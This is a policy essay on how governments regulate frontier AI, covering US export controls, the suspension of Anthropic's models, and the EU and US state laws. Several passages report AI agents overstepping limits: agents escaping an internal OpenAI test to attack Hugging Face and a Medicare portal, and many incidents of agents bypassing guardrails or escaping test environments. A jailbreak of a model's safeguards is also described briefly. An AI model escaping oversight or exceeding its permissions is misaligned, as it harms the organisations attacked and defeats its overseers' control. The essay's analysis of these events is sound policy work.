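But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't imply slow adoption by criminals. An attacker doesn't need an ethics committee's approval and can use a tool that fails nine times in ten. Institutional slowness also delays defence, since a hospital that takes three years to buy an AI system may take just as long to replace old software that AI can break into. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how firms were preparing, it found that frontier AI is exposing weaknesses faster than many of them can respond, according to a summary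 by the law firm TLT (2026).

The main model behind the Hugging Face attack had not spread through the economy at all. Dangers of this kind depend on how quickly a developer's most capable model gains access to tools and networks, and slow adoption of AI across the economy provides no protection against that.

Narayanan and Kapoor support duties on developers that reduce uncertainty, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because these would be useful whoever turns out to be right about the future. Someone who accepts their view could support part of Australia's plan while opposing a licence requirement for training models. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the dispute as one between worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to the people who hold it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an internet forum, suggests that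 their original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if so, that isn't evidence about how fast AI spreads.

### Rules that aim at the wrong target

Early rules can also address the wrong problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, sorting AI systems mainly by their intended use. After ChatGPT became popular, legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models before they could pass the Act. California's SB 53 was less than a year old when a state official said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

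The Productivity Commission concludes that good regulation requires patience and that rules based on "speculated harms" will tend to be too broad. It also doubts that a new law gives companies the certainty they often ask for. Judges have already interpreted the old rules, but nobody knows how they will interpret a new one.

Early rules can also discourage investment and new products. The Productivity Commission cites studies which found that, under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), European firms cut data storage by 26% relative to American ones and investment in technology ventures fell by 24%. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. The commission notes that most of this evidence covers only the short term, and that some of the effects may have other causes. The comparison is also of limited use for frontier AI, because the GDPR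 applies to almost every organisation that holds personal data, including very small ones, while Australia's proposed duties would cover a handful of developers.

The value of waiting to regulate depends largely on whether a government can correct an early rule. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and, if it has the right target, prevents $4 billion of expected harm a year. Legislators have a 40% chance of choosing the right target now and would have an 80% chance in two years. The table compares three policies over ten years.

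| Policy | Years 1–2 | Years 3–10 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now and never revise | $0.6 billion a year | $0.6 billion a year | $6 billion |
| Wait two years, then act | Nothing | $2.2 billion a year | $17.6 billion |
| Act now and revise after two years | $0.6 billion a year | $2.2 billion a year | $18.8 billion |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side needs to prove. Waiting is much better than a permanent early rule and slightly worse than an early rule that legislators later revise. Sceptics have good reason to doubt that revision will happen, since companies build their procedures around a rule and officials become attached to it. But acting early may be the quickest way to learn. Mandatory incident reports would show legislators where the harm is, so the 80% chance might depend on having passed some rule first. The example also assumes that nothing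 irreversible happens in the first two years.

Another way to keep rules from going out of date is to regulate how a company manages risk instead of listing the risks. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister in the Australian government, outlined this approach in October 2026. The state would set a standard for a company's safety process, and the company would be responsible for finding, testing and reporting its own risks, according to *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Charlton compared this to workplace safety and banking supervision. He thought voluntary codes are often too weak under competitive pressure and detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models.

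A process standard addresses the complaint about obsolescence, but one of the commission's concerns about the guardrails was that they regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, and so did not directly prevent harm. A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. This criticism is fair where a regulator can measure results, as it can with road deaths. But a regulator can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a rule works, so for the worst risks it can inspect little besides the process, and how well the standard works will depend on how good the inspectors are.

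### When the government makes things worse

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and co-authors, a group based largely at Stanford, examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people intend. They call regulation misaligned if it doesn't suit the harm that prompted it or if its goals conflict. For example, testing a model for racial bias may require data about people's race that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting. Each of the four proposals also needs officials who can tell a good safety report from a bad one, and governments have had trouble hiring them.

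One consequence could be regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large companies may even welcome demanding rules, because a $50 million compliance cost is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but half of revenue for a rival with $100 million. Sceptics gained new evidence for this suspicion in September 2026, when Dario Amodei's plan to pace AI development included a request for a narrow exemption from competition law. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or using the law to keep out competitors.

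A law can reduce this danger by exempting smaller developers, though the exemption has to be updated as the cost of training falls. Companies can also capture a government that has no AI law. The Productivity Commission acknowledges that incumbents can use voluntary codes to mask the need for direct regulation or to delay it. Large developers have both called for rules and opposed particular bills, so a company's support for a law is poor evidence that the law is good or that it is a ploy to protect the company.

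The argument about expertise is harder to answer. After Australia's announcement, the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" But existing regulators would need the same experts to cover frontier AI under their present powers. The choice is partly whether to gather scarce experts in one place or spread them among dozens of agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute is some evidence that a government can recruit capable evaluators when it pays for them, although the institute has no enforcement powers and so has not had to combine technical skill with a regulator's legal work.

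Libertarians worry most about political abuse. The Cato Institute complained that officials had used a broad power, with little explanation, to impose export controls on a leading developer. A new licensing agency could give officials a stronger power. A president might delay a licence for a company that had criticised him, or require changes to a model's political answers as a condition of approval. One reply is that the officials in Cato's example acted without a new agency. A statute could leave officials less discretion than they have now by defining when the government may act, requiring written reasons and letting the company appeal to a court. These limits work only if judges and legislators enforce them, and Cato has reason to doubt that they will act quickly enough to help a company waiting to release a model.

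### What changed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 most weakened the claim that harm happens at the point of use, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal with no deployer involved. The case for waiting until harms appear is also weaker for hacking by AI agents, since those harms have now appeared. Waiting remains reasonable for dangers that nobody has yet observed, if they are also reversible.

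Britain relied on existing regulators, and its legislators have noticed gaps. In November Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps, including no statutory powers to examine models, no controls on internal deployment and no power to stop dangerous activity. This is a political judgment, not a measurement, but the committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members come from parties that disagree about much else.

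The investigations by state attorneys general and the FTC support the view that old, general laws cover more than a strict reading of the gaps would suggest, though all of the investigations came after the harm.

The case for resilience became stronger, because Hugging Face stopped the attack even though safeguards on commercial models hampered its defence. The events also gave sceptics better evidence of government failure, because American officials acted against a developer although they had published few criteria for doing so, and the industry did ask for relief from competition law.

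They showed much less about how dangerous AI is overall. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents exceeded bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Those incidents range from bypassing a guardrail to escaping a test environment, so the total is a poor measure of severity. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor in its direct effects. That is consistent with a technology that misbehaves often but has so far done limited damage, and also with the early stages of a more serious problem.

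The year also did not settle how quickly AI will spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay rose after the disappointing release of GPT-5, which they found strange because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one alarming summer should not lead anyone to reject their thesis.

### Facts and values

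Several of these disputes are about facts, such as how fast AI spreads. Surveys can track this if they distinguish trying a chatbot from depending on one. The Productivity Commission reports that in early 2025, 82% of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five. Such figures don't distinguish firms that use AI to draft emails from those that use it to control payments.

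The size of the added risk is also a factual question. Researchers could give some people a frontier model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups find software flaws. Loss of control has no comparable group without AI, so the evidence will be more indirect. Regulators' capacity is easier to examine. A government can count its qualified staff, give them a developer's safety report with known errors, and see how many of the errors they find.

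In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution against a $500 billion loss breaks even if it cuts the chance of the loss by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who expects a cut of 1 point will support it, and someone who expects 0.1 will not. Better evidence could in principle lead these two to agree, but it would not end the wider argument, because people also disagree about how much precaution an uncertain catastrophe deserves.

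Now suppose both agree on 0.1. The precaution then prevents an average loss of $500 million but costs $1 billion. The Productivity Commission would weigh expected harm against expected cost and reject it. Another person might accept it for the same reason that people insure their houses, paying more than the average loss to avoid ruin. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake. The second person's view is more compelling when the loss is harder to recover from, but it can't justify unlimited spending, since a country could bankrupt itself by insuring against every unlikely catastrophe.

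People also disagree about whether to trust governments or companies more with dangerous decisions. Those who fear an overbearing state more than a careless company will want strong proof before giving officials power over AI, while those with the opposite fear will ask developers to prove that their models are safe. When the evidence is thin, whoever has to supply the proof will usually lose, so the choice of who bears that burden can decide the policy.

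## Can governments fill the gap with powers they already hold?

A new law can take years to pass, so officials worried about a model will look first at the laws they already have. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of American law, considers whether a president could use existing laws to track and license advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. It concludes that a full system of that kind would almost certainly need new legislation.

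Several existing laws could still fill part of the gap. The government could make safety testing a condition of federal contracts, although a company could avoid the tests by giving up the contracts. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict dealings with foreigners, but it exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights count. The survey ranks the Defense Production Act and export controls highest.

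### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so the government could get the goods it needed for national defence. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence.

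President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on this power to make developers of the most capable models report to the department. They had to describe their training runs, how they protected their weights, and what happened when testers tried to make the models misbehave. By late January 2024 the department said it had begun requiring these reports.

Critics doubted that the act allowed this. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that the act's purpose is to secure supplies of critical goods by giving some contracts priority, building stockpiles and expanding production. Reports about risks that have not yet materialised have little to do with that purpose. The Institute for Law & AI found the published legal objections weak, but agreed that an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime was unusual. Section 705 covers information that the president considers necessary to administer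 the act, so the dispute is largely about whether monitoring AI models is part of administering it.

No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any new use of section 705 depends on a later extension.

Even at its strongest, section 705 lets the government collect information but not stop a release. Another part of the act lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, so officials could in theory reserve AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Officials used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic, but to get more masks and ventilators made rather than to restrain an industry.

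Section 708 may be more useful to developers that want to slow down together. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a defence against competition lawsuits over actions under those agreements. The survey suggests that such an agreement could set a pace for larger training runs. Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the act, so a president could use it to give Dario Amodei much of the exemption he asked for in September 2026.

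### What counts as an export

Export controls are more forceful because the government can forbid a transaction until it grants a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Its list has more than 3,000 entries and covers software and information as well as machines.

If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its California office, US regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A control on a model can therefore affect who may work on it.

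BIS usually adds controls by publishing a rule, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. In August 2022 BIS used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The government keeps such letters private, and they often precede broader public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

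The export regulations generally exempt published software, which anyone can get and pass on freely. This exemption helps the regulations survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Model weights may deserve less protection, because a computer can run them but a person cannot read them. The exemption makes export controls weakest against models with published weights, which are also the models that nobody can recall.

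### The order of 2 June

In May 2026 the White House invited the heads of several developers to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and let China take the lead.

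Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model, and the final version cut this to 30, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, explains. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

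1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

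Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order does not define a trusted partner or explain what happens if officials still have concerns after 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public, and that nothing limits how long a model might then stay limited to those partners. Among early critics, Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought such open-ended orders could give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI.

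### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review warned that businesses that had built Fable into their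 products could lose service even if all their staff were American.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

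It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If these claims are true, the suspension prevented little harm, but both come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale.

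On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for official research. Through the directive, the government had therefore obtained several things the voluntary order was meant to encourage.

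### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

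OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and the people defending computer networks. It called the limited launch the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the government had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the framework, and several senators wrote to ask for information about it. In the autumn the administration added the September accord and a demand from its new task force that developers disclose incidents.

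### Was the directive lawful?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services. But it finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, including citizens of allied countries.

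A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export. A person who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access. Its sponsors presumably think BIS needs the extra power.

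The department could reply that access lets a rival gradually copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The regulations on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

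Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a particular answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. This theory would fit weapon instructions better than it fits the directive, which covered both models regardless of what they were asked.

The procedure is also in dispute. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation process for emerging technologies. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

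A court may never resolve these questions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Judges usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A future plaintiff would mainly have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and might lose weeks of business before getting a ruling.

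### Licensing in all but name

On 2 June no American developer needed permission to release a model. By the end of the month Anthropic had lost its best product until officials relented, and OpenAI was waiting for approval to sell to the public. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a programme is voluntary only in name when companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government.

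The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. OpenAI was already discussing its launch with the administration before the Anthropic directive, so it might have agreed to a limited release anyway. Nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused, but a company planning to spend billions on its next model would be reckless to assume they would have done nothing.

The Cato Institute opposes licensing, but Londoño (2026), writing for Cato in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, concludes that the informal system could be worse than a Food and Drug Administration for AI. A formal agency has to give technical reasons and allow appeals, and Congress can supervise it. Under the informal system, no company could learn in advance what would make its model safe enough or too dangerous to release.

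The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it worries more about what officials could do next with the same discretion, such as secretly naming one political party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

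The agencies may also lack the capacity to do the work. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration had cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's staff by a third, although the June order gave that agency a leading part in designing the tests. With too few experts, officials could approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and 30 days leaves little time to settle a disagreement with the developer.

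Large developers could also benefit from the arrangement. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" predicts that leading companies will welcome a process in which they help choose who gets early access, since it could strengthen their position against smaller rivals. This is compatible with the fear that officials will bully developers, because case-by-case decisions may favor companies with good connections at the expense of those without them.

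Some observers suspected that the June directive continued an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after they disagreed over military uses of its models, and a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the directive counts against this suspicion, because it suggests that officials were responding to what the models could do. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. But the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution, rather than making a request as it did with OpenAI. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it treated the two companies differently because of their models or because of the companies themselves.

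### The case for speed and secrecy

Export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's best defence in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She describes a sweeping suspension as the conservative choice if officials thought the bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking tools. On this view, officials should stop the access first and argue about the technical evidence later, because consulting the public would take months and attackers need only days.

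Some secrecy is also sensible. Lutnick's letter soon leaked, so if it had described the bypass, anyone could have tried the technique. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold.

But these reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. Officials could hide a technique while publishing who makes the decision, what standard they apply and how a company can appeal. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private.

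An emergency order suspending a model is easier to defend if it expires unless officials produce better evidence. Speed matters most at the start, when they may have to guess the probability of an attack. Within a week, they can have experts reproduce the bypass and try it on weaker models. The results could change how long a suspension is justified. In a hypothetical case, a bypass creates a 10% chance of a $2 billion attack, so the expected harm is $200 million. If suspending the model costs its users $50 million a day, the suspension is worthwhile for up to four days. If the chance of an attack is 50%, the expected harm is $1 billion, and even an 18-day suspension costing $900 million is worthwhile.

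Congress could write such a limit into law, and one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an emergency power over dangerous models. The Commerce Department could also improve the rules without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish them under 0Y521, the control list category it uses as a holding place for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know roughly where the threshold was. The courts would still have to decide whether access to a model is an export.

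### Which gaps did these powers fill?

The June directive supplied some of the five things that a regulator needs much better than others.

| Requirement | What the directive supplied | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protection against foreign military intelligence | Any clear basis for dealing with American criminals or accidents |
| Authority over the developer | Immediate compliance by Anthropic | Much hold over models with published weights |
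| Suitable power | A way to cut off access | A stated standard for restoring it |
| Expertise and information | A report by Amazon's researchers | A published government evaluation |
| Time to act | Access cut off within hours | Action before the public release |

The legal tool was also a poor fit for the danger. Lutnick's letter restricted access by foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to check, it could have kept serving all Americans, including criminals, while cutting off hospital security teams in Canada. Within Anthropic, the letter barred foreign engineers from using the models but not their American colleagues.

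The June order's classified tests cover hacking ability, so a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review. The order also asks developers for access before they share a model with partners, but it does not require them to use the model safely in their own research. Internal use can cause harm too, as the GPT-5.6 episode showed. Within days of the administration's approval, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from OpenAI's internal test and attacked Hugging Face.

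## What have the new frontier AI laws covered, and what have they left out?

No law had set out what Anthropic needed to fix before it could restore Claude Fable 5, but the European Union and three American states have written laws specifically for companies that train frontier models. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose information, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor, and the EU can take a model off the market.

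### Which developers are covered?

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Their most extensive duties apply only to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

Only a handful of models exceed the states' threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. By then many of the models above the threshold will no longer be at the frontier. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

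The state laws count the computing power used to train a model and later refine it, but not the extra computation that can improve its performance when it is used.

A smaller company can have duties without facing a civil penalty for ignoring them. Under the California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a start-up with revenue of $200 million that trains a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. But the statute's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as do New York's. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it sells much.

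A developer cannot avoid these laws by moving its office. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes every major developer. The news site Arab48 reported in October 2026 that the EU had questioned Chinese companies as well as American ones. The EU's safety duties still apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights if the model carries systemic risk.

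### Europe can restrict a model

Every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works, tell businesses that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model carries systemic risk, the company must also:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks;
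- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, with a grace period for models already on the market. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

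Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and its chapter on safety and security is for companies whose models carry systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

### California makes developers keep their own promises

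California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, decide whether their safeguards are good enough, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

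The law therefore turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty but leaves most of the content to the company. A developer that promises to test every model for hacking ability breaks the law if it skips a test, but one that promises only weak tests can comply by running them. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, would be lawful on those terms.

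Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report dangers or violations.

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be $600 million. A $1 million penalty gives a company little reason to buy an expensive precaution, although the bad publicity from a lawsuit might give it more.

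*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness because a company may break its commitments without leaving any sign that outsiders can see.

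### New York adds an office and Illinois adds an audit

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended law copies most of SB 53. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million that Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives for the original text.

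New York is stricter than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the large developers will share its costs. The state can therefore pay for expertise without competing for money with schools and hospitals, though it still has to find the experts.

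The law also requires large developers to register. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. This differs from a licence requirement because officials do not use the statement to judge whether a model is safe. Illinois has a similar registration requirement.

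Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes significantly further than the other two because it requires a yearly independent audit. Registration begins on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor take effect on 1 January 2028. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois attorney general can seek them.

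The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses some obvious conflicts of interest between developers and their auditors. Neither may have a financial stake in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to the company's board and nobody has to publish the findings.

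In Illinois, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors want to keep their clients, which is also a problem with the accord. The audit also tests compliance with the law, which mostly means compliance with the developer's own framework. If a framework promises one test of hacking ability a year for a model that changes every month, the auditor can confirm that the test took place without deciding whether one was enough.

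SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. California took up outside checking separately in 2026. SB 813 deals with independent verifiers, private bodies that a government authorises to check developers, and AB 1405 deals with AI auditors.

### The limits of "catastrophic"

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

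This leaves out much of the hacking that criminals already do with AI. If a gang directs a model step by step through a hospital's network, a person is overseeing the attack, and the model has not evaded its user's control. The damage threshold may also exclude large campaigns. Attacks that cost 40 hospitals $50 million each would cause $2 billion of damage, but each might count as a separate incident, well below the threshold. The EU's list of systemic risks includes cyber offence without requiring the model to act alone.

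The duty to report incidents is narrower still. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to death, injury, or harm on the catastrophic scale. A warning would be most useful before any such harm occurred, because nobody can recall the stolen copy. New York and Illinois also copied the wording that led a California official to say that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. Their shorter deadlines will not help if developers and officials agree that an incident does not have to be reported.

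A high threshold limits the number of reports a regulator has to read. If developers had to report every agent that exceeded its permissions, each might send thousands of reports a year, and a small office could miss an important one. But a legislature could ask for a brief monthly count of minor incidents and a full report on every theft of weights or break-in at another organisation.

### Do the laws reach internal deployment?

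Under the state laws, a developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that under SB 53 these risks include a model getting round internal oversight. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change.

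These duties could have given California advance notice of the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, but no power to prevent it. An official who read a worrying summary could pass it to the attorney general, who could sue if OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled the public, but the official could not order OpenAI to keep its filters on. The law's release reports would not have covered the main model involved either, because developers publish them only when they make a model available to others, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype.

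In Europe, whether the AI Act applies to models during testing is disputed because the Act has an exclusion for research and testing. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

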